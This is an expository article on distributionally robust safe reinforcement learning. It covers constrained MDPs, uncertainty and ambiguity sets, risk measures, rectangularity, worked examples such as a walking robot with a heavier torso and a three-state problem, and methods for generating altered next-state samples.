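# Distributionally robust safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics are uncertain

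## Safe reinforcement learning and how changed dynamics break it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns a higher total. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for behaviour the designers want to limit, and searches for a way of acting that scores well while keeping the cost within a budget. The agent usually trains in a single environment, often a simulator, but the physics may differ where it is used. Distributionally robust safe reinforcement learning describes the possible physics with a probability distribution and looks for behaviour that keeps the cost within budget even if that distribution might be wrong.

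Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and to run, using a set-up with all the standard elements. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps. At each step the robot is in a *state* $s$, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and takes an *action* $a$, a set of motor commands. Its *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state; here a neural network computes it. The *transition model* $p$, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It reflects all the physical properties of the robot and the ground, such as mass and friction. Each step also yields a *reward* $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for doing the task, and a *cost* $c(s,a)$, which is 1 if the joint angles are too large and 0 otherwise.

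The usual way to compare policies is by the discounted sum of these numbers over time. Each number $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Queeney and Benosman use, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a cost now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the steps never end. For example, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

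### The constrained problem

Write $J_{p,r}(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of reward when policy $\pi$ runs under dynamics $p$, and $J_{p,c}(\pi)$ for the same total of cost:

$$J_{p,r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{p,c}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the random outcomes of each action. The safe reinforcement learning problem is then

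$$\max_\pi \; J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B,$$

where $B$ is the safety budget. A decision problem with these parts is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping a separate cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. If a collision carries a penalty of 100, an agent will still collide whenever it expects to gain more than 100 by doing so, and the designer may have misjudged the penalty's scale. With a budget, the designer specifies the limit directly. Many algorithms still use a weighted sum of reward and cost internally, but they adjust the weight during training until the budget holds.

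Queeney and Benosman set the budget in their robot experiments to $B = 100$, which makes sense as a limit on the average number of unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps. Every policy would meet this budget if it applied to the discounted total cost, because a cost of at most 1 per step never has a discounted total above 100. A robot that reaches the limit at a steady rate, with one unsafe step in ten, has a discounted total of about 10.

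### Critics and the Bellman equations

An algorithm cannot improve a policy without some estimate of where each action leads. The quantity it needs is $Q^\pi_{p,c}(s,a)$, the expected discounted cost from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, together with its counterpart for reward. Both satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi_{p,r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{s,a}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi_{p,r}(s',a')\big],$$

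$$Q^\pi_{p,c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{s,a}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi_{p,c}(s',a')\big].$$

In words, the cost from the current state onward equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next state onward. Here $p_{s,a}$ is the distribution of next states after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The dynamics enter the right-hand side only through the next state, and most of the methods for making training robust intervene there.

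A robot has far too many states for a table of $Q$ values, so the algorithm fits a neural network, called a critic, to each of the two functions. It does this without a formula for $p$, by running the current policy in the training environment (the "nominal environment" in the literature) and storing each step as a record $(s, a, r, c, s')$ in a *replay buffer*. It then repeatedly draws a random batch of records, 256 at a time in Queeney and Benosman's experiments, and computes a Bellman target for each. The target is the recorded reward or cost, plus $\gamma$ times the critic's value at the recorded next state and an action that the current policy picks there. The algorithm then updates the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output at $(s,a)$ and the target.

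The critic's target depends partly on the critic's own output, so every update to the critic would also change the target. To keep the target more stable, the algorithm computes it from a second copy of the critic, the target network, whose parameters move only 0.5% of the way towards the current critic's at each update.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the buffer holds a step on which the robot earned a reward of 0.8 and incurred a cost of 1, and that at the recorded next state the target networks give 60 for future reward and 12 for future cost. The targets are

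$$0.8 + 0.99 \times 60 = 60.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.88.$$

If the cost critic currently outputs 11 for this state and action, the update raises that estimate. Suppose a heavier robot, making the same move from the same state, would have sunk lower and landed in a state where the critic outputs 20. The target would then have been $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$. But no heavier robot ever ran in the nominal environment, so the buffer has no such transition, and the critic converges to the lighter robot's future cost.

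### A heavier torso

The nominal robot has a torso density of 1,000 in the simulator's units. Queeney and Benosman tested their trained policies at densities from 500 to 1,500. The task, the definition of a bad joint angle and the policy stay the same across these tests; only $p$ changes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, set up the general problem in nearly the same way, with one CMDP for the simulator and another for the production environment. The two CMDPs differ only in their dynamics and starting states.

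A policy that met its budget in training could exceed it at a torso density of 1,500. The same motor commands now have to hold up more weight, so the legs fold further before they straighten. The policy reacts to the current state, but it learned those reactions on a lighter body, and the state may not include the torso's density. If the joints go out of range on 130 steps per episode instead of 95, the policy no longer meets a budget of 100.

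Optimisation makes this worse. Whenever wider strides earn more reward, the best policy under a budget of 100 spends close to 100, and nothing in the nominal problem pays it to keep a margin. One could train to a stricter budget, say 70, and hope that the difference absorbs the change. Tangri and Calliess show what that takes: the margin has to exceed the gap between the policy's cost in the simulator and its cost in production. With identical starting states, they bound this gap by

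$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step and $\varepsilon$ is the average mismatch between the two next-state distributions along the policy's path in the simulator. They measure the mismatch by total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Put in $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a mismatch of one per cent, and the bound comes to 99, when the discounted cost could not have exceeded 100 in the first place.

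This upper bound can be very loose. For example, in a simulator without randomness, the total variation distance between two next-state distributions is 1 even if the next states differ only slightly. But the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflect a real effect. A single altered step puts the robot in a different state, and every later step starts from there, so small errors in the physics can add up to a large change in total cost.

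Experiments also show this failure. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) reports that policies trained only on nominal dynamics exceeded their budgets in all six altered simulations tested. Domain randomization, which trains across simulators with varied physical parameters and optimises the average, did no better in those simulations. Its policies for a race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped met the budget in simulation but exceeded it on the real hardware.

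### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can mean several things here, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the dynamics in a form that helps to separate them:

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

with $f^*$ an unknown function and $w_t$ random noise.

The noise is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness within one model. Even someone who knew $f^*$ perfectly could not predict which way the robot's foot will slip on the next step. The expectations in the Bellman equations average over this randomness. One branch of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning puts more emphasis on unlucky outcomes, but usually within one fixed environment. A robot that seldom has unlucky outcomes at its nominal weight may still consistently exceed its budget when it is heavier.

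*Epistemic* uncertainty is estimation error. The agent has seen a finite number of transitions, so its estimate of $f^*$, or its critic, is wrong in places. More data from the training environment reduces this error.

Queeney and Benosman use *model uncertainty* to mean uncertainty about which transition model will hold at deployment. Ten million more steps with a robot of density 1,000 would not reveal whether the finished robot has a density of 1,400. They call this uncertainty irreducible, which is right if one can only collect nominal data, but weighing the finished robot would remove some of it.

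Robust safe reinforcement learning addresses model uncertainty by replacing the single $p$ with a range of candidates, either a set of transition models or a set of distributions over them. The goal is a policy that stays within budget across that range. Queeney and Benosman still take plain averages over the noise within each candidate, and they leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. This omission matters because their guarantees concern the exact $Q$ functions, while the algorithm has only a neural network fitted to the states in the buffer.

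### What an expected-cost budget permits

Even if a policy met its budget under every candidate model, individual episodes could still be unsafe, because the budget only limits an average across episodes. A robot that over-bends its joints on 100 steps of every episode meets a budget of 100, but so does one that over-bends on all 1,000 steps of one episode in ten and never in the others. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) makes the same point about driving, where one unsafe manoeuvre can cause a crash.

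*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the difference can be calculated exactly. The agent has two actions. Going left earns some reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was; going right ends the episode. If the limit is five units of damage, an agent that keeps count can go left five times and then right without ever exceeding it. An agent without memory can go left with probability 5/6 at every step. It also averages five units of damage and earns the same average reward, so the two agents are equivalent under an expected-cost constraint. But the agent without memory exceeds five units in $(5/6)^6$, or about a third, of its episodes, and exceeds ten in about 13 per cent.

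Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the alternatives. Four of the seven formulations they review are enough to show the range:

| Constraint | Condition | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le B$ | Single episodes far over budget |
| Joint chance | $\mathbb{P}[\text{any state is unsafe}] \le \delta$ | Unsafe states in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes |
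| Almost-sure total cost | $\mathbb{P}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le B] = 1$ | Unsafe steps in every episode, up to the budget |
| Almost-sure cost per step | $\mathbb{P}[c_t \le \xi] = 1$ at every step | Costs up to $\xi$ at any step |

When the cost counts unsafe steps, a budget on expected cost also limits the probability that an episode is ever unsafe, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps at least 95 per cent of episodes free of them. A budget of 100 gives no guarantee about this probability, which can never be above 1 anyway. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that a suitable cost can enforce a probabilistic constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. A policy can meet the probabilistic constraint and still exceed the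 budget. For example, a robot that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred, and stays there for all 1,000 steps, averages ten unsafe steps per episode. It satisfies a 5 per cent limit on unsafe episodes but exceeds the 0.05 budget by a factor of 200.

Methods from control theory aim for the stronger property of keeping the system out of unsafe states altogether. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* that these methods often need additional assumptions about the dynamics, which are uncertain here. Both that paper and Queeney and Benosman's therefore define safety by expected total cost. Robust training requires the average cost to stay below $B$ under a wider range of dynamics, but a policy can still meet this requirement while having some episodes of very high cost.

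## Choosing which dynamics to guard against

Before robust training, a designer has to decide which transition models to treat as possible and how to combine a policy's results under them into one figure for reward and one for cost. The four main options are the average over a distribution of models, the result under the worst model in a set, the average under the worst distribution in a set, and a risk measure that gives bad models extra weight. A policy can meet the cost limit on one of these measures and far exceed it on another.

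### The average and the worst case

Domain randomization uses the average. The designer chooses a distribution $\mu$ over transition models, for example by letting the walking robot's torso density vary uniformly between 500 and 1,500, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big] \le B.$$

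The algorithm draws a batch of simulator settings from $\mu$, runs the policy in all of them in parallel and averages the results. As and colleagues describe $\mu$ as a prior for the unknown parameters of the real system. The method therefore needs a simulator with adjustable physics and some idea of how likely each setting is. Some authors call this approach "soft-robust", but Grand-Clément (2026) warns in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the term has several meanings.

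Averaging is the least cautious of the four. Suppose a policy takes 70 unsafe steps per episode on robots in the lighter half of the range and 125 on robots in the heavier half. Its average is 97.5, which meets a budget of 100. But if the finished robot is heavy, it will average 125 unsafe steps per episode for as long as it runs.

The worst-case formulation drops the probabilities. It replaces $\mu$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of models:

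$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B.$$

Here $\inf$ means the lowest value over the set and $\sup$ the highest. Queeney and colleagues start from this problem. They credit the underlying theory to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it separately in 2005. They credit the version with constraints to Russel and colleagues and to Mankowitz and colleagues, whose papers first appeared in 2020. Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics. With constraints, the adversary picks once to minimize reward and once to maximize cost. The two choices can differ, a point made by As and colleagues. If the heaviest robot earns the least reward and the lightest one incurs the most cost, the solution guards against both conditions, even though no single robot could be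 both heaviest and lightest.

The designer now needs only a boundary between possible and impossible models. If the real dynamics lie inside it, the policy meets its budget. Grand-Clément gives a probabilistic version, in which the policy's worst-case bound holds at least 95 per cent of the time if the procedure for building the set from data captures the true model 95 per cent of the time. This helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't help much with model uncertainty, because more nominal data only narrow the confidence intervals around the nominal robot's dynamics, which differ from those of the deployed robot. The designer therefore has to use knowledge about deployment to choose the size of the set.

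### Distributions that may be wrong

An uncertainty set treats a torso density of 1,450 exactly like one of 1,050, even if the designer knows that 1,450 is rare. The distributionally robust formulation, which Xu and Mannor set out in 2010, keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. It uses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions over models and takes the worst average:

$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}^+} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big] \le B.$$

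The ambiguity set for reward, $\mathcal{U}^+$, may differ from the one for cost. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places the distributionally robust approach between the Bayesian and worst-case ones, since it uses prior information without fully trusting it. Designers can describe the set in several ways, and the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) reports that limits on moments, such as the mean and variance, are more common in this approach than in worst-case problems. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to distributions with several peaks, which would suit a robot that will carry either a light battery or a heavy one.

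A small example shows how cautious the distributionally robust approach is. Suppose a floor is either dry, with a 20 per cent chance of slipping on each step, or wet, with a 60 per cent chance. The designer thinks the two are equally likely, but allows the probability of a wet floor to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The chance of slipping is 40 per cent on a plain average and 60 per cent under the worst model, a wet floor. Under the worst distribution, where the probability of a wet floor is 0.7, it is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$, or 48 per cent.

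The designer could instead have taken the worst slipping probability between 32 and 48 per cent, with the same result. Grand-Clément proves that the same reduction works for whole decision problems if the distributions treat states independently, the environment draws a fresh model at every step, and the set of mean models is compact and convex. Under those assumptions only the mean of each distribution matters, so the distributionally robust problem equals a worst-case problem over the mean models. An ambiguity set is then a way of using probabilities to specify a smaller uncertainty set.

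The risk-measure formulation needs only one distribution $\mu$ and a degree of risk aversion. Queeney and Benosman apply a risk measure $\rho$ to the disagreement between models at every step, so that the cost critic satisfies

$$Q^\pi_{\rho,c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho_{p_{s,a}\sim\mu_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi_{\rho,c}(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

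Each model gives one expected future cost, and $\rho$ combines the distribution of these costs into a single number. One common choice, conditional value at risk, averages the costs over a chosen fraction of the models, taking those with the highest costs. The reward critic has the same form, with extra weight on low values. The policy maximises the risk-adjusted reward while keeping the risk-adjusted cost within $B$. Caution can range from the plain average up to nearly the worst model that $\mu$ includes.

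Queeney and Benosman prove that, for the risk measures they use, this problem is equivalent to a distributionally robust one in which every distribution in the ambiguity set is a reweighting of $\mu$. The risk measure can therefore give more weight to the wet floor, but it cannot add an icy floor that has zero probability under $\mu$.

The label "robust" covers more than one of these formulations. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, describes robust safe methods as maximising worst-case return while meeting the constraint across an uncertainty set. It lists both Queeney and Benosman's method and SPiDR under this description, although SPiDR maximises average reward rather than worst-case return and adds a penalty to the cost.

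### A new model every step, or one for good

Drawing a new model at every step makes the mathematics easier, but a robot's weight, for example, does not change between steps. Domain randomization usually draws one model and keeps it for a whole episode, which is more realistic but makes the problem harder to solve. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy in this setting is intractable in general, even with only two possible models. The best policy may also need memory, because earlier steps can reveal which model is running. As and colleagues acknowledge this but search among policies without memory for simplicity.

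The expected cost can be much higher when the dynamics are fixed but unknown than when they change at random on every step. For example, a fallen robot might incur a cost of 1 per step until it gets up. On one floor it never gets up, and on another it always gets up after one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted costs are 10 and 1, so if the two floors are equally likely, the average is 5.5. If the floor is instead chosen at random on every step, the robot has an even chance of getting up each time, and the expected cost is $1/(1 - 0.9\times 0.5) \approx 1.82$.

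Mild risk aversion at every step may not make up for this. An average over the worst three quarters of the models puts a weight of two thirds on the bad floor, which raises the cost to $1/(1-0.9\times\tfrac23) = 2.5$. This is still less than half of 5.5, the plain average over floors that stay the same. The step-by-step cost reaches 5.5 only when the weight on the bad floor is about 0.91. So a designer who takes "risk-averse" to mean "more cautious than domain randomization" could be mistaken if the real difference persists and the risk aversion is weak.

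### Distances between models

Designers who cannot list the possible models often take every model within some distance of the nominal one. The choice of distance decides what kind of change the policy will withstand. Let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution of next states after some action, and $q$ an altered one. With a finite number of states, three common distances are

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,\hat p) = \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-\hat p(s')|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{\hat p(s')},$$

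$$W(q,\hat p) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat s',s')\sim\nu}\big[d(\hat s',s')\big].$$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance $W$ also accounts for how far it moves. Here $\nu$ is a plan for moving probability from nominal next states $\hat s'$ to altered ones $s'$, and $d$ is the distance between two states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a state that has zero probability under $\hat p$.

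A KL set therefore contains only models that keep all the probability on the nominal *support*, the next states that have positive probability under the nominal model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact in its proofs. Once the radius is large enough, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst next state in the support, and increasing the radius further has no effect. If that state has a nominal probability of 0.1, a radius of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ is enough.

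The contrast is clearest in a simulator without randomness, where each action has exactly one nominal next state. A KL set of any radius then contains only the nominal model, so training against it adds no robustness. A total variation set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary send the robot to any state with probability 0.1, including physically impossible ones. A Wasserstein set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move the next state by a distance of 0.1 every time, or by 1 one time in ten.

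A heavier torso changes almost every next state by a little, and a Wasserstein set describes that well. A total variation set of radius 0.1 would exclude the heavier robot, because total variation treats any two different states as equally far apart, even if they differ by only a millimetre. But a Wasserstein set needs a sensible distance $d$ between states, and a robot's state mixes angles, speeds and heights. Queeney and colleagues use a more general quantity, the optimal transport cost, in which $d$ need not be a true distance. In their experiments, $d$ is the squared relative difference between the actual and nominal change in each coordinate, averaged over the coordinates. For example, if a joint moves by 0.12 radians instead of the nominal 0.10, it contributes $(0.12/0.10 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ to the average.

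*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls it "support shift" when the test dynamics lead to states that never appear in training. A formulation that lets the dynamics leave the training support accounts for such states, but the learner may have no data about them.

The same issue arises with ambiguity sets, which are sets of distributions over models. A risk measure only reweights the models that $\mu$ already contains, while a Wasserstein ambiguity set also allows each model to shift slightly. Grand-Clément shows that the mean models of the distributions in this set are those obtained by shifting each sampled model, within a limit on the average shift, and then averaging. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Wasserstein ambiguity sets partly because the resulting problem has a solvable form.

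### Rectangularity

Nearly all of these methods assume that the worst case may differ freely from one state and action to the next. In symbols, the uncertainty set is a product,

$$\mathcal{P} = \bigotimes_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

and the name for this property is rectangularity. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a recent robust safe method, uses a typical example in which $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every next-state distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the nominal one. Queeney and Benosman make the corresponding assumption about $\mu$, which in their method is a product of separate distributions $\mu_{s,a}$.

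Rectangularity makes dynamic programming possible, which means solving a long problem one step at a time through a Bellman equation. The worst-case cost satisfies

$$Q^\pi_{\mathcal{P},c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $q$ is a candidate next-state distribution and $V(s')$ is the worst-case cost from $s'$ onward, averaged over the actions that the policy may pick there.

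To compute the right-hand side, an algorithm finds the worst next-state distribution for each state and action separately. This works because combining these distributions gives a model that also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. If the states shared one limit, the choice at one state could restrict the choices at others, so combining the separate worst cases could give a model outside $\mathcal{P}$.

Grand-Clément shows that there is little room to relax the assumption. The Bellman recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular, at least after all mixtures of its members are added. Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof uses a single rewarding state, which the adversary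 tries to keep the agent away from for as long as possible. The adversary can achieve the longest possible absence exactly when the map of permitted moves contains a round trip that visits every state once, and finding such a trip is a classic hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general.

The same assumption can make policies too cautious. A robot's torso has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular set may let the adversary make it heavy when the robot pushes off the ground and light when the robot needs weight for grip. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that natural statistical descriptions of uncertainty, such as a joint confidence region for all the parameters, are usually not rectangular. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*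 (2026) gives a simple alternative that limits the distance between the whole model and the nominal one with a single constraint, $D(p,\hat p)\le\psi$.

One compromise is *s-rectangularity*, where the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Grand-Clément also describes a set that allows at most $K$ departures from the nominal dynamics along any trajectory. Dynamic programming works for this set if the state includes the number of departures remaining. This set suits occasional disturbances, such as gusts of wind, better than a lasting change such as a heavier torso, which affects every step.

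### A three-state example

As and colleagues built a very small problem in which domain randomization fails even though every simulator is close to reality. The agent starts in state 0, which carries no reward or cost, and chooses between two actions. Either action takes it to state 1 or state 2, where it stays forever. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 gives neither.

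Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the mismatch is 0.1. In every simulator, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Staying in state 1 forever costs $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so an action that leads there with probability $q$ costs $0.9\times q\times 10 = 9q$. The budget is 5.4, the simulated cost of action 1.

Reward equals cost in this problem, so the average formulation picks the highest-cost action that its constraint allows. This is action 1, which has a real cost of 6.3. Action 2 is the only safe choice, with a cost of 4.5 in simulation and 5.4 in reality. As and colleagues show that the same failure occurs for any positive mismatch up to 0.25 and for any training distribution over these simulators.

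They use the example only against domain randomization. The calculations for the other formulations, which follow here, are not theirs.

A risk measure also leads to action 1, because every simulator uses the same probability, 0.6, and reweighting them doesn't change it. It would have worked if the simulators had differed enough. Suppose half of them set each probability 0.1 too low and the other half 0.1 too high. The averages would be the same as before, but a risk measure that uses only the worst half would give costs of 6.3 and 5.4, which leads to action 2.

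The worst-case formulation works even when the simulators agree. If the adversary can shift a probability of 0.1 from state 2 to state 1 at the first step only, the costs of actions 1 and 2 become 6.3 and 5.4, and only action 2 is feasible. An ambiguity set gives the same result if it is a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the identical simulators, with total variation as the distance between models, because its mean models then cover the same shift. An ambiguity set that contains only reweightings of the simulators leads to action 1, as the risk measure does. In this simple case, the worst-case shift adds 0.9 to the cost of each action, so a designer who knew the size of the mismatch could have trained to a budget of 4.5 instead.

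Now allow the same shift of 0.1 at every state, as a rectangular set with a uniform radius would. State 2 is no longer a safe place to stay, because the adversary can move the agent from there to state 1 with probability 0.1 at each step. Its worst-case cost $v_2$ satisfies

$$v_2 = 0.9\,(0.1\times 10 + 0.9\,v_2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_2 = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74.$$

Action 1 then has a cost of $0.9\,(0.7\times10 + 0.3\times4.74) = 7.58$, and action 2 has a cost of $0.9\,(0.6\times10+0.4\times4.74) = 7.11$. Choosing between them at random gives a cost between these two values, so no policy meets the budget, even though action 2 is safe in reality.

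| Dynamics | Cost of action 1 | Cost of action 2 | Feasible with a budget of 5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every simulator | 5.40 | 4.50 | Both |
| Reality, or a worst-case shift at the first state only | 6.30 | 5.40 | Action 2 |
| At most one shifted step per episode | 6.30 | 5.40 | Action 2 |
| At most two shifted steps per episode | 6.54 | 5.72 | Neither |
| A shift at every state | 7.58 | 7.11 | Neither |

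Action 2 is ruled out in the last row because every state gets the full radius, although the real mismatch affects only one of them. Rectangularity alone does not rule it out, since the set with a shift at the first state only is also rectangular, with a radius of 0.1 there and zero elsewhere. A designer who knows where the simulator is unreliable can avoid the problem by varying the radius across states. Without that knowledge, limiting the number of shifted steps to one also keeps action 2 feasible, but a higher limit does not.

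### Choosing among the four

| Formulation | What the designer supplies | What it guards against | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over a distribution | Likely models with their probabilities, usually from an adjustable simulator | High average cost, but not high cost in one particular model | Some models may exceed the budget, or later tests will catch them |
| Risk measure over a distribution | One distribution and a degree of risk aversion | Bad models that the distribution already contains | The distribution covers reality, and a worst-case search is too difficult |
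| Worst distribution in an ambiguity set | A distribution and a limit on how wrong it may be | Wrong probabilities and, with a Wasserstein set, nearby models that the distribution leaves out | Probabilities are informative but unreliable |
| Worst model in an uncertainty set | A set of models, often a nominal model with a radius at each state and action | Every model in the set, however unlikely | Exceeding the budget is unacceptable, and the designer knows enough to keep the set small |

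## Constructing the next-state samples

Whichever formulation a designer chooses, the algorithm has to compute Bellman targets under dynamics other than the nominal ones. This requires the next states that the same action in the same state would have led to on, for example, a heavier robot or a wetter floor, and the replay buffer doesn't contain them.

An algorithm can get such next states in four main ways. It can rerun the step in a simulator with different physical parameters, let an adversary interfere with the robot's actions during data collection, sample from transition models learned from data, or alter a recorded next state.

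### Rerunning the step in a simulator

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses the most direct method. The agent acts only in the nominal simulator, but for each update the algorithm also computes the next state in three altered copies of the simulator, for example with three different pole lengths in a task where a cart balances a pole. The target uses the lowest of the three critic values, or their average in a milder variant. Larger sets of copies gave similar results. The robust agents see more next states than an ordinary agent, which could have explained their advantage, but an ordinary agent trained on many more samples, and more varied ones, still did worse. A follow-up, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues,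 2020), added constraints.

This method needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state and has adjustable physics. Work by As and colleagues reruns steps in the same way but uses the results to compute a cost penalty. The extra simulation adds little training time on a modern graphics processor; As and colleagues found that training with up to 32 altered copies took only slightly longer than training with ordinary domain randomization.

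The resulting next states obey the simulator's physics. If a heavier robot's foot would have hit the ground sooner, the altered copy shows the impact, and no hardware is at risk. But the simulator can only show changes for which it has a parameter. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) lists wear and tear and aerodynamic effects among the disturbances that may be intractable to simulate. In one of As and colleagues' experiments, the training simulator for a race car left out the forces between tyre and ground, and the test simulator included them. Widening the throttle parameter's training range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 could not make the simulated car skid without those forces, and domain randomization still exceeded the budget.

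The designer also has to vary the right parameter. When Queeney and Benosman trained with domain randomization on the parameter they later changed in the tests, such as torso density, the policies met the budget in 76 per cent of test cases. When they randomized a different one, such as friction, the figure was 55 per cent, hardly better than the 51 per cent without randomization.

### Letting an adversary interfere

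Adversarial data collection creates the disturbances while the robot is running. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) train a second policy, the adversary, to make the first, the agent, perform badly. In one version, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the other, the robot executes a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$, at every step. They compare the first version to sudden pushes and the second to a constant force.

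Neither version changes the physics, but both are equivalent to changing it from the agent's point of view. In the first version, an agent that chooses $a$ in state $s$ faces the next-state distribution

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\hat p_{s,a} + \alpha\,\hat p_{s,\bar a},$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal model. Tessler and colleagues show that training against this adversary solves a robust problem whose uncertainty set contains all such mixtures, and that the set is rectangular. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm for this version that needs roughly as few samples as any method can guarantee in the worst case.

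The formula also shows that the method is limited to mixtures of next states that the nominal robot could have reached with some action. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a heavier robot is like one with an adversary pushing against it, which is reasonable as long as the motors can produce that push. The motors can't make the floor slippery, though. Some adversaries apply forces to the robot's body instead, but Kuang and colleagues point out that someone has to design those forces by hand for each task.

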